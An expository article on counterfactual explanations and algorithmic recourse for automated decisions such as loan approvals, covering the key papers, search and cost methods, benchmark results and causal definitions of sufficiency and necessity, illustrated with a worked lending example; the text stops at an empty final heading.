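# Actionable explanations of classifier decisions, and whether people make the changes they suggest

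## What is an actionable explanation?

An actionable explanation tells a person what to change about their situation to get a different result from an automated decision. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were £5,000 higher. Lending is the standard example in the research, but the same problem arises in hiring, bail and medical treatment, where a computer program can also make decisions that matter a good deal to the person affected.

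The program is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to a class, such as "approve" or "reject". It bases this decision on features, which are measured properties of the input. For a loan, these might include income, debt and length of credit history. Each possible applicant can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates "reject" from "approve", and an applicant who wants the other decision has to cross it.

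### One applicant, two fixes

Suppose a lender's classifier uses income, debt and years of credit history, with money in thousands. It approves anyone whose income is at least 40 and whose debt is at most 10. It also approves anyone with at least 10 years of credit history, whatever their income and debt. An applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 15 and 4 years of history meets neither condition, so the lender rejects her.

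| What she changes | Income | Debt | Years of history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 15 | 4 | Reject |
| Income only | 40 | 15 | 4 | Reject |
| Debt only | 35 | 10 | 4 | Reject |
| Income and debt together | 40 | 10 | 4 | Approve |
| Waits six years | 35 | 15 | 10 | Approve |

She can change the decision either by waiting six years or by both raising her income to 40 and cutting her debt to 10. Making only one of those two changes would not be enough. Larger changes, such as raising her income to 60 and clearing her debt, would also work, but each goes at least as far as one of these two options.

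### Where the terms come from

Anyone can work out those fixes by hand because the lender's rule fits in two sentences. Learned classifiers are seldom so easy to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 adjustable weights. They proposed explaining decisions without interpreting the weights, by giving a counterfactual explanation, a term they coined for a statement of changed feature values under which the classifier would have decided differently. In their example, a lender has refused someone with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have made the offer at £45,000. They were writing during a legal debate over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation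 of automated decisions, and part of the appeal was that a lender could provide such a statement without disclosing how its model works. They looked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, which requires a measure of distance between sets of feature values, but they thought several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the closest one alone.

The paper prints counterfactuals for five students scored by the law-school network. For two of them, both Black, the change that would have brought an average predicted score included becoming white. These two counterfactuals describe the network accurately and are good evidence that race affected its output, but no student could act on them.

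Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features, which are those the person could change by doing something. Algorithmic recourse has since become the usual name for advice on what to change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Their method searches only through permissible changes, so age stays fixed and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. It produces a "flipset", a list of changes any one of which would flip the decision. For example, one made-up applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or pay a debt of $3,250 down to $1,000. They worked with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For these classifiers, the search can also prove that no permissible change would flip the decision,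 which means the applicant has no recourse while the model stays in use.

Researchers have since come to use the two terms interchangeably, as in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). This causes harm only when someone mistakes a counterfactual for advice.

A feature attribution instead scores each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing one. For the applicant above, it might give negative scores to income, debt and history, but no target values for them.

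### Three questions

The applicant may want to know why the lender rejected her, what would have changed the decision, or what she can do now. Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one explanation to answer all three questions.

American credit law mostly requires lenders to explain why they refused credit. A lender must send the applicant a notice with its principal reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out how different this is from a counterfactual. The official commentary on the rules suggests that the lender compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants, then report the factors on which she falls furthest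 short. Neither method looks for a change that would reverse the decision. A notice to our applicant could truthfully list income, debt and short history without telling her that a longer history would be enough on its own, while income and debt would have to change together. Conversely, if the lender told her only to wait six years, the advice would be sound, but she wouldn't know that her debt had counted against her.

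People also ask for explanations so they can contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contestability, which is about getting a past one revoked. Suppose the lender's file is wrong and the applicant has actually held accounts for 14 years. A counterfactual about credit history would point her to the mistake. The one about income and debt, though equally correct, would lead her to try to earn more and repay faster when she only needed the record corrected. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about using counterfactuals to find such errors. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own what-if scenarios on the model.

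The question of what would have changed the decision is only about the classifier. Either row marked "approve" in the table is an answer, and giving it takes no knowledge of the applicant's life. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, ask which profile would have received the loan, and they treat this as a restatement of "Why was I rejected?". They base this on a finding from social science that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. That seems fair as an account of ordinary conversation, but the credit notices show that a lender can answer "why" without describing any profile that would have succeeded.

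European law has moved towards this second question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be given an explanation that lets them understand which of their data were used in an automated decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, although the Court did not require it.

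What this person can do is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on how the world works outside the classifier. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of a student who gets five of ten multiple-choice questions right and fails a calculus exam. Had she picked A on question 3 and B on question 6, she would have scored seven and passed. That statement is correct but useless for the resit a week later, for which she needs to revise derivatives and integrals.

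Counterfactual explanations can mislead in a subtler way when features move together. In an example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If she changes one feature at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people like her save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her savings, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The raise in the counterfactual was two and a half times as large as necessary. Links between features can also work against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who raises his income by changing jobs, which resets his length of employment, another feature in the model. The lender still refuses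 him, even though he has reached the income given in the explanation.

Whether a change is actionable also depends on the individual's circumstances. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, call a change plausible if it respects the constraints of reality, and achievable if the person in question could bring it about. More education is plausible for people in general but not achievable for some of them. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, let each person mark features as off limits before the search begins. With stricter limits, the remaining recommendations more often failed to change the model's decision or led to unrealistic profiles. Our applicant may be unable to take on more hours because she looks after a parent. If she marks income as off limits, she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen,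 which it does by one year per year whatever she does.

### Four things to test

Researchers can test whether a suggested change alters the classifier's output, whether it resembles what people do, whether people make it, and whether those who make it then get the other decision in practice. A suggestion that passes one of these tests may still fail the next.

Whether the suggested changes flip the classifier's decision is by far the easiest thing to check, by running the classifier on the changed values. An explanation that passes this test is called valid. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets in *CEL*, and most of the methods that explain one case at a time achieved perfect validity. A method that looks for one rule to suit a whole population scored only 0.17 on a census dataset, but for individual explanations validity has become more or less a minimum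 requirement. The benchmark also measured how large each change was, how many features it altered and how typical the resulting profile was of the data. A computer can calculate all of these without a person looking at any of the explanations.

Judging whether a suggested change resembles what people do requires records of what people have done. A typical end point is limited evidence, because few people may have reached it from the applicant's starting point. For example, many borrowers may have an income of 40 and a debt of 10, while hardly any got there from 35 and 15 within a year or two. Asemota and Hooker make this objection to methods that check only whether a suggested profile lies near observed ones, since recourse requires a profile that this particular person could reach. They compare suggested changes with longitudinal data, which are measurements of the same people at two or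 more times. The paper acknowledges that these records do not show whether anyone made a change on purpose. A common change may also fail to help the applicant: many borrowers pay off a little of their debt, but if she reduces hers from 15 to 12, the lender will reject her again.

Whether people follow a suggestion depends on their own judgement and effort, and computed scores are a poor guide even to the judgement. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports an attempt to predict human ratings of explanations from the standard automatic measures. Adding more measures did not improve the predictions and often made them worse. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites earlier work in which users called small, sparse changes unrealistic or undesirable. Even a good rating does not show that someone will act,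 because the applicant may think a repayment plan sensible and never start it. Records of past behaviour do not show whether people follow advice either, since the people whose incomes rose may have been promoted, with no advice involved.

By the time she has made the recommended change, the lender may no longer be using the classifier that produced the explanation. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that a lender could freeze the model for her, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual if she met its terms within a set period. Without such a promise, the advice can stop working because people follow it. When a lender retrains its model on data that include people who followed its recommendations, the new model may score them differently. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore requires that the updated model still accept everyone whose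 change would have satisfied the original. The advice can also fail when the scoring stays the same. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers people who compete for a limited resource, where widespread improvement raises the threshold for acceptance. If the lender can fund only a limited number of loans, and enough other applicants have also reached 40 and 10, it may by then require an income of 42.

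## How is a suggested change computed and scored?

Most methods search through altered versions of the person's features and keep the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's decision. Wachter and colleagues allow any alteration but penalise those far from the person's present situation. Ustun and colleagues first specify which changes the person could make, then search for the easiest one that changes the decision.

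### Searching by small adjustments

To train a neural network, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of known cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the inputs instead. Let x be the applicant's present features, x′ an altered version of them, f(x′) the score the classifier would give that version, and y′ the score she needs. The search looks for the x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

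λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part of the total is a penalty for missing the score she needs, and the second is the distance between her present features and the altered ones. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. When λ is small, changing almost nothing gives the lowest total even though it misses the target, so the computer solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough. The search can get stuck at a point where every small adjustment raises the total, even though a better answer exists elsewhere, so the computer starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

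The penalty applies to predictions above the target as well as below it. Two of the five law students in the paper already had above-average predictions, so the counterfactuals that would give them an average prediction lower their entrance exam scores.

At each step, the computer uses the slope of the score to choose which way to move each feature. This works for a neural network, whose score changes gradually, but not for our lender's rule, where raising an income from 35 to 36 makes no difference to the decision, so there is no slope to follow. Even on smooth scores, the search can be unstable, according to *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). For linear classifiers, that paper restates the task as a linear programme, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve exactly.

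For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in every feature, after dividing each by its median absolute deviation:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |x − x′| / MAD

A feature's MAD is the median gap between people's values and the median value, calculated over a set of people. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD makes a change count for less in a feature on which people differ a lot. Adding up the absolute changes, instead of their squares, also tends to leave most features alone. With squares, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing to the total, so the search changes every feature a little. With absolute changes, each further unit of change in a feature adds the same amount, so the total is kept low by concentrating on the feature that moves the score most relative to what it adds.

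One law student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Using squared distance with no rescaling, the search suggested an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. A one-point change in grade average counted the same as a one-point change in exam score, although grade averages span a much narrower range. After rescaling by the standard deviation, the suggestion was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

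The search also treated race, coded as 0 or 1, as an ordinary number, and at first gave this student a value of −1. This was fixed by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the result closer to the student's original data.

### The smallest change depends on the ruler

The rejected applicant can either raise her income by 5 and cut her debt by 5, or wait six years.

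| How the lender measures change | Income and debt together | Waiting six years | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units, history in years | 10 | 6 | Waiting |
| Raw units, history in months | 10 | 72 | Income and debt |
| MADs of 10 for income, 5 for debt, 3 for history | 1.5 | 2 | Income and debt |
| The same, but 2.5 for debt | 2.5 | 2 | Waiting |
| Number of features changed | 2 | 1 | Waiting |

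In the third row, the joint change scores 5/10 + 5/5 = 1.5 and waiting scores 6/3 = 2. In the fourth row, the people in the lender's data have more similar debts, so the MAD for debt is 2.5 and the same repayment scores 2 instead of 1. The recommendation switches from the joint change to waiting, even though the applicant and the classifier are the same.

Dividing by the MAD fixes the problem in the first two rows, because converting a feature from years to months rescales its MAD by the same factor. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* calls the distance scale-free only "in some limited sense", and the fourth row shows one reason for that qualification. The formula also fails when more than half the people share one value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero. Categorical features, such as type of housing, need a separate rule. DiCE, a method from *Explaining Machine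 Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) that returns several suggestions at once, adds 1 to the distance for any change of category and 0 otherwise.

None of these numbers measures effort. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders who scale features differently may give different explanations, and that a change that is easy for one person may be very hard for another. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) say in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions before. They got the best results with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many judgements of the form "this change is harder than that one" into a single scale, but only when large language models supplied the judgements in place of people. The cost function they recommend therefore depends partly on a language model's estimates of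 what people find hard. Experiments such as the one by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, can test whether people accept the changes that score as small.

### Choosing from a list of permitted changes

Ustun and colleagues look for an action a, meaning a change to each feature, that solves:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

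A(x) is the set of actions open to a person whose features are x. For an immutable feature such as age, the only permitted change is zero, and a feature such as education can only rise. Others, such as the number of credit cards, take only whole numbers. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) adds constraints that link features. For example, someone with no savings account must have a savings balance of zero, and extra years of account history must come with extra years of age.

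The computer then lists the permitted changes for each feature and calculates their costs in advance. A solver picks one entry per feature, which can always be "no change", so that the weighted total reaches the approval threshold at the lowest total cost. In the paper's experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

The method needs a linear classifier, and our lender's rule is not linear in income, debt and history. It becomes linear if we restate it as points for passing three tests. An income of at least 40 earns one point, a debt of at most 10 earns one, and at least 10 years of history earns two. Approval requires at least two points, and the applicant has none. Using the costs from the third row of the table, the income point costs 0.5, the debt point 1 and the two history points 2. The lowest-cost way to get two points is to change income and debt, at a total of 1.5. If she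 cannot raise her income, the lowest-cost option is to wait for the history points. If she also cannot wait more than two years, she can get only the debt point, which is not enough for approval, and the solver can prove that she has no recourse.

A search by small adjustments cannot prove that no change would reverse a decision, because it can miss one that exists. Any such proof also depends on which changes are permitted. If the limits are loose enough, almost everyone has recourse in theory, including someone who would have to raise their income from $50,000 a year to $1 million.

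A list of allowed changes can also be too permissive. In one experiment on credit data, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependants as changeable. One suggested change for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model had evidently learned to treat such a late payment as favourable, and nothing in the list ruled out the change.

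They propose measuring cost by how far a person would have to move up or down the population's ranking on a feature. One version sets an action's cost to the largest such move it requires. Another assigns a higher cost to upward moves near the top of the ranking, so going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has more than six times the cost of going from the 50th to the 55th. Like the MAD, both depend on who is in the population, and by default both treat a one-percentile move as equally hard in every feature.

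Percentile costs are more convincing as a way to audit a classifier. The same researchers trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on data without anyone under 35, then set both to approve a tenth of people. Under the first model, the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14, so half of them had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles. Under the second, the median was 0.66. In a different credit dataset, they traced a lack of recourse to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with one recording only recent defaults, which can change with time.

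### What the automatic scores measure

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compare methods on four main scores besides running time, and their definitions are fairly standard.

A method's validity is the share of its suggestions that are valid. It doesn't depend on the size of the change, so telling our applicant to double her income and clear her debt counts as much as telling her to reach an income of 40 and a debt of 10.

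Proximity is the distance between the old and new profiles, so lower is better. The benchmark rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, then takes the straight-line distance. Because of this rescaling, a single very rich applicant in the data would widen the income range and make everyone else's pay rise look small. The benchmark scores every method with the same measure, regardless of which distance the method minimises.

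Sparsity is the number of features changed, and lower is again better. It ignores the size of each change, so a small pay rise and a tripled income both count as one. Waiting therefore always scores best for our applicant, even if it would take thirty years.

Plausibility is harder to define, and researchers calculate it in several ways. Ahmed and colleagues take the average distance from the suggested profile to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. Furman and colleagues fit a statistical model to the cases that the classifier puts in the desired class and calculate how likely the profile is under that model. The "oracle score" in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* checks whether two independently trained classifiers also assign the profile to the desired class. Asemota and Hooker object that a person may be unable to reach a common profile.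 They also warn that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the majority, so favouring dense regions could give minorities worse explanations.

None of these scores uses data on human behaviour. The training data describe many people at one moment, so they don't record anyone raising their income or paying off a debt.

### Twenty-seven methods compared

Ahmed and colleagues ran 27 methods on four datasets covering census incomes, reoffending among American defendants (the COMPAS data), Boston house prices and credit defaults. They used four types of classifier, including a linear model and a small neural network, and gave each method up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction. The 27 methods include Wachter and colleagues' but not Ustun and colleagues'.

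They also checked whether each method performed as its inventors had reported. They had the original code and data for 18 of the 27 methods. Where they could compare figures, they counted a result as reproduced if it came within 15% of the published one. All the numerical claims they tested held up for only three methods: APAS (57 of 58 figures reproduced), CFVAE (all 32) and ProPlace (18 of 20). Others did much worse, including Diverse Dist. (57 of 132).

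The benchmark's test of Wachter and colleagues' method used only a small artificial example and did not repeat the law-school or diabetes experiments. The suggested changes flipped the decision whether or not the distance measure divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, but dividing cut the change in the more heavily penalized feature from 0.24 to 0.003. This confirms that the distance measure affects which change the search finds, but it is weak evidence that the benchmark's version performs as the original did.

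The table gives results for six of the methods on the credit data, with a neural network as the classifier. CoGS is designed to change few features, CFVAE searches a compressed representation learned from the data, and APAS, ProPlace and ROAR are designed to find suggestions that remain valid when the model changes.

| Method | Validity | Features changed, of 20 | Distance moved | Distance to nearest real cases |
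|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.70 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| APAS | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| CoGS | 0.98 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ProPlace | 1.00 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| CFVAE | 1.00 | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| ROAR | 1.00 | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

CFVAE's suggestions look most like real cases but are furthest from where the person started. CoGS changes one or two features and produces less typical cases. *PAR* (2026) likewise reports that more plausible suggestions often have to be larger. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, the methods with the closest counterfactuals risked placing them where data are sparse.

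Changing few features does not always make a suggestion less plausible. Ahmed and colleagues say it often does, and they cite the method of Wachter and colleagues on the COMPAS data as an example. But in their own COMPAS results for a neural network, that method changes one feature and its suggestions lie 0.01 from real cases, while ROAR changes all seven and its suggestions lie 0.27 away.

They rightly conclude that no method is best overall, but some are clearly worse than others. With neural networks, APAS matches or beats the method of Wachter and colleagues on all four scores in three of the four datasets. The real gap may be wider, because the reported averages are consistent only if the benchmark leaves failed suggestions out of the distances. The distance of 0.17 in the table for Wachter and colleagues' method covers only the 70% of cases it solved, which were probably the easier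 ones.

Results also depend heavily on the classifier. On COMPAS, the LARR method succeeded in every case with the linear model and in none with the neural network. Ahmed and colleagues report in their tables that the method of Wachter and colleagues took under a second on linear models but about 40 seconds on the COMPAS and credit neural networks, although they describe it as consistently taking under a second. Feature Tweak, which works on collections of decision trees, always flipped the decision with small changes but took over 11 hours on the credit data.

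Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Ahmed and colleagues tested stability by repeating the COMPAS runs with four random samples of cases, and reported only minor variation. The repeats agree with one another, but some differ greatly from the main results. CFVAE's validity with the neural network averaged 0.77 across the four samples, compared with 0.38 in the main table, and DiCE's average distance with the linear model was 1.25 rather than 0.35. The choice of sample is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

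A more serious problem for anyone hoping to act on the advice is that ROAR changed all 20 features in the credit data, including sex and age group, which the benchmark declares fixed. Three other methods also changed all 20 with the linear model. Some of the changes may be tiny, since the count includes any difference. None of the four scores measures whether a suggestion changes fixed features.

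## Is the cause of a rejection the same as what would reverse it?

Changing a cause of a rejection does not always reverse it. Suppose a loan applicant's low income and short credit history both helped cause her rejection. Lengthening her credit history would be enough to get her approved, but raising her income alone would not. Logicians, philosophers and statisticians have all worked out definitions that separate these two kinds of cause.

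### The definitions on the loan example

Let x be the applicant's present feature values, f the classifier and S a set of features.

- S is a reversing set if some profile that differs from x only in S gets the other decision, and no smaller part of S would do. In symbols, there is an x′ that equals x outside S and has f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- S is a sufficient reason if every profile that agrees with x on S gets the same decision, and no smaller part of S would do. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that equals x on S.
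- A but-for cause is a single feature that forms a reversing set by itself.
- An actual cause is, roughly, a feature that would make the difference once some of the others had been altered.

The lender rejects anyone who has less than 10 years of history and either an income below 40 or a debt above 10. The applicant meets all three conditions. The sufficient reasons for her rejection are {history, income} and {history, debt}, because each pair guarantees a rejection whatever the value of the third feature. The reversing sets are {history} and {income, debt}. The second set counts, even though it has more features, because changing only income or only debt would not work. Only history is a but-for cause, because it is the only feature that would reverse the rejection if changed alone.

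Papers use different terms for these ideas. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls a sufficient reason an abductive explanation and a reversing set a contrastive one. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) uses "but-for cause" for a reversing set of any size, so income and debt together count as a but-for cause.

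### Why income counts as a cause at all

The but-for test, which comes from law, fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Removing only the lightning or only the match would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test. The same is true of the applicant's income and debt, because either alone would block approval.

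Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this in definitions published in 2001 and 2005, which allow changes to the surrounding facts. Suppose the applicant's debt had been 10. The lender would then have rejected her at an income of 35 and approved her at 40, so income is an actual cause of her rejection. Debt is also an actual cause, by the same argument.

In the 2015 paper, Halpern no longer allows the surrounding facts to change, only to be held at their actual values. Income alone is then not a cause, but income and debt together are, and income is part of that cause. If the features do not affect one another, holding some of them at their actual values makes no difference, so the causes are exactly the reversing sets. Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations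 in Image Classification*, count any part of a cause as a cause.

The older definitions can also pick out features that no minimal fix would involve. In another of Halpern's examples, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on. Moving B or C to 0 turns it off, and moving A does nothing. But if B had been at 1, A's position would have mattered, so the older definitions count A as a cause. Someone who wants the lamp off can ignore A, so the 2015 definition is better for giving advice. Biradar and colleagues also object that the older kind of actual cause is always a single feature. Calling income and debt separate causes hides that the applicant has to change both.

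### Each kind of set determines the other

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the reversing sets, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would make that untrue. Anyone with a complete list of the sufficient reasons or the reversing sets can therefore work out the other.

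When some features are fixed and the rest are free to vary, the decision can flip if the free features include a whole reversing set. The fixed features therefore guarantee the decision only if they include at least one member of every reversing set. This is also enough, because no whole reversing set is then free to change.

For the loan, {history, income} shares history with {history} and income with {income, debt}. In the other direction, {income, debt} shares income with {history, income} and debt with {history, debt}, and {history} shares history with both.

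The theorem also helps catch an error in the paper's running example, a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for anything long, "reads" for anything short that starts a new thread, and "reads" for a short follow-up only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only sufficient reason for "reads". If that were right, the theorem would imply that changing the thread alone flips the prediction, but the tree also predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author. The missing sufficient reason is {length, author}. The example therefore has the same structure as the loan, with length in place of history.

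The theorem adapts a result from 1980s research on diagnosing faulty systems, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes it as instrumental in listing explanations of both kinds. The difficulty of listing them depends on the classifier. For a decision tree with yes/no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a computer can find every reversing set in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features, but the same is not true of sufficient reasons.

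It also follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some reversing set. The applicant could therefore learn from either list that income, debt and history all matter, but only the reversing sets show her which ones to change together.

Neither list includes target values. Calling {income, debt} a reversing set means only that some change to the two will work. An applicant who moved to an income of 36 and a debt of 14, for example, would still be rejected. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, fix this by using ranges. In their example, a classifier judges a patient called Susan, who is 55 or over, overweight and of blood type A, to be susceptible to a disease. There are six ways to change both her weight class and her blood type, and only some of them reverse the decision. Their more general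 explanation is the condition "overweight or blood type A, B or AB", which Susan meets. Any change to her weight class and blood type that makes this condition false reverses the decision, if her other features stay the same. For the loan, the equivalent condition is "income is below 40 or debt is above 10". Any change that makes it false gets the applicant approved, so her targets are an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10.

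### Sufficient for the rejection, or for an approval?

The word "sufficient" causes confusion because it can refer to the decision the applicant received or to the one she wants. Her short history and low income are sufficient for the rejection. From this she can tell that paying off her debt alone won't get her a loan. To plan how to get one, she needs to know what would be sufficient for approval, even if her other features change in the meantime.

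A second applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 8 and 4 years of history. Raising his income to 40 would reverse his rejection, but if he then buys a car on credit and his debt rises to 12, the lender will reject him again. Income alone is a reversing set for him, but his approval would depend on both income and debt. The lender should therefore tell him that he needs to raise his income to 40 and keep his debt at 10 or below. An ordinary counterfactual explanation leaves out the debt limit, because it lists only what has to change. The first applicant's two options don't have this problem, because ten years of history is enough at any income and debt, and an income of 40 with a debt of 10 is enough at any length of history.

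Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation should always include the features that people must leave alone. He adapts the earlier lender example (income plus five times savings must exceed $225,000) so that savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000, so he qualifies with a total of $250,000. If the bank tells him only that his income and deposit suffice, he may decide he no longer needs the savings and spend $20,000 of them. His total then falls to $150,000 and he loses the loan.

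Beckers therefore distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency. Income and deposit are weakly sufficient here, meaning that they lead to approval as long as nobody interferes with anything else. Savings of $45,001 are directly sufficient, because five times that amount clears the threshold whatever happens to the other features. Beckers recommends a compromise, strong sufficiency, in which the explanation also lists features to protect. The bank would tell the applicant that his income and deposit are enough provided that he does not touch his savings.

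All three concern what happens when someone acts, which patterns in data may not reveal. In the same example, only people with savings above $1 million rent a safe deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a method that uses only patterns in the data could identify having a box as a sufficient condition for a loan, even though renting one would not help anyone get approved.

Someone who wants to guarantee a result needs a sufficient explanation. Someone who wants to reverse a bad result needs a counterfactual one, again with a list of features to protect. Actual causes are useful to people who have a good result and are thinking of changing something. Beckers describes an applicant with an income of $250,000, a deposit of $50,000 and savings of $125,000. She would get the loan even with no income, since five times her deposit is already enough. Her income also guarantees the loan by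 itself, but an income of $200,000 would not. She would want to know this before moving to a lower-paid job and spending her savings.

Without this extra test, a sufficient explanation can be a bad guide to action. In an office with working sprinklers, a fire is enough to ensure that the building does not burn down, because it sets off the sprinklers, but starting a fire is a bad way to protect a building. By Beckers's definition, the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival, because having no fire would have explained the survival better, without relying on the sprinklers.

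Beckers proves that when features do not affect one another, the three kinds of sufficiency coincide and every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is an actual cause. If we treat our applicant's income, debt and history as independent, her income is therefore an actual cause of her rejection by this definition too. But a raise may help someone pay off a debt. To account for such links, Beckers assumes complete knowledge of how each feature affects the others. Because full causal models are notoriously hard to obtain, as Beckers admits, the paper is more useful as a standard for good advice than as a way to produce it.

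### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Few actions are certain to work, so statisticians ask how likely a factor is to be necessary or sufficient. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define these for a factor x and an outcome y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened.
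- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that y would have happened with x, given that neither happened.

A rejected applicant with a short credit history wants to know the chance that a long history would have led to approval. If x is a long history and y is an approval, this chance is the probability of sufficiency. If x is a short history and y is a rejection, the same chance is the probability of necessity. Two researchers can therefore report the same quantity under different names.

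These probabilities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change. Suppose a lender assigns a budgeting course at random, then approves 60% of those who took it and 40% of those who did not. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, anywhere from a third to all of the people who would be rejected without the course could be approved with it. Out of every 100 people, 60 would be rejected without the course. If the course harms nobody's chances, it gets exactly 20 of them approved. At the other extreme, it gets all 60 approved but causes the other 40 to be rejected. Anyone with access to a classifier can avoid this problem by running it twice on the same person with different inputs. But that only shows how a higher income would change the score, not whether the course would raise that person's income.

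Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two terms differently. They take a collection of real or altered profiles and calculate:

sufficiency = P(decision | condition)

necessity = P(condition | decision)

Suppose at least 10 years of history always leads to approval, and 30 of the 100 approved altered versions of the applicant's profile have it. A long history then has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of only 0.3, because the other 70 were approved on their income and debt.

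The LENS program looks for the smallest conditions whose sufficiency passes a chosen threshold. In a test on 50 people from a census dataset, with all features allowed to vary independently, LENS found less demanding changes than DiCE for the vast majority of people, and DiCE found no equally good option that LENS had missed. However, LENS tries every combination of features, which is feasible only when there are few of them.

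Watson and colleagues also tested what happens when a change in one feature affects others. Their example is a 23-year-old man in a German credit dataset. When they treated features as independent, the lowest-cost options, such as getting a highly skilled job, had a cost of 1. When they added causal links, turning 24 became an option at a cost of 0.07, because a change in age can affect other features. The options also included becoming female. The example is only an illustration, because they assumed the causal equations. They also set the required probability of success at zero, so a listed change need not work reliably.

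### The reference distribution

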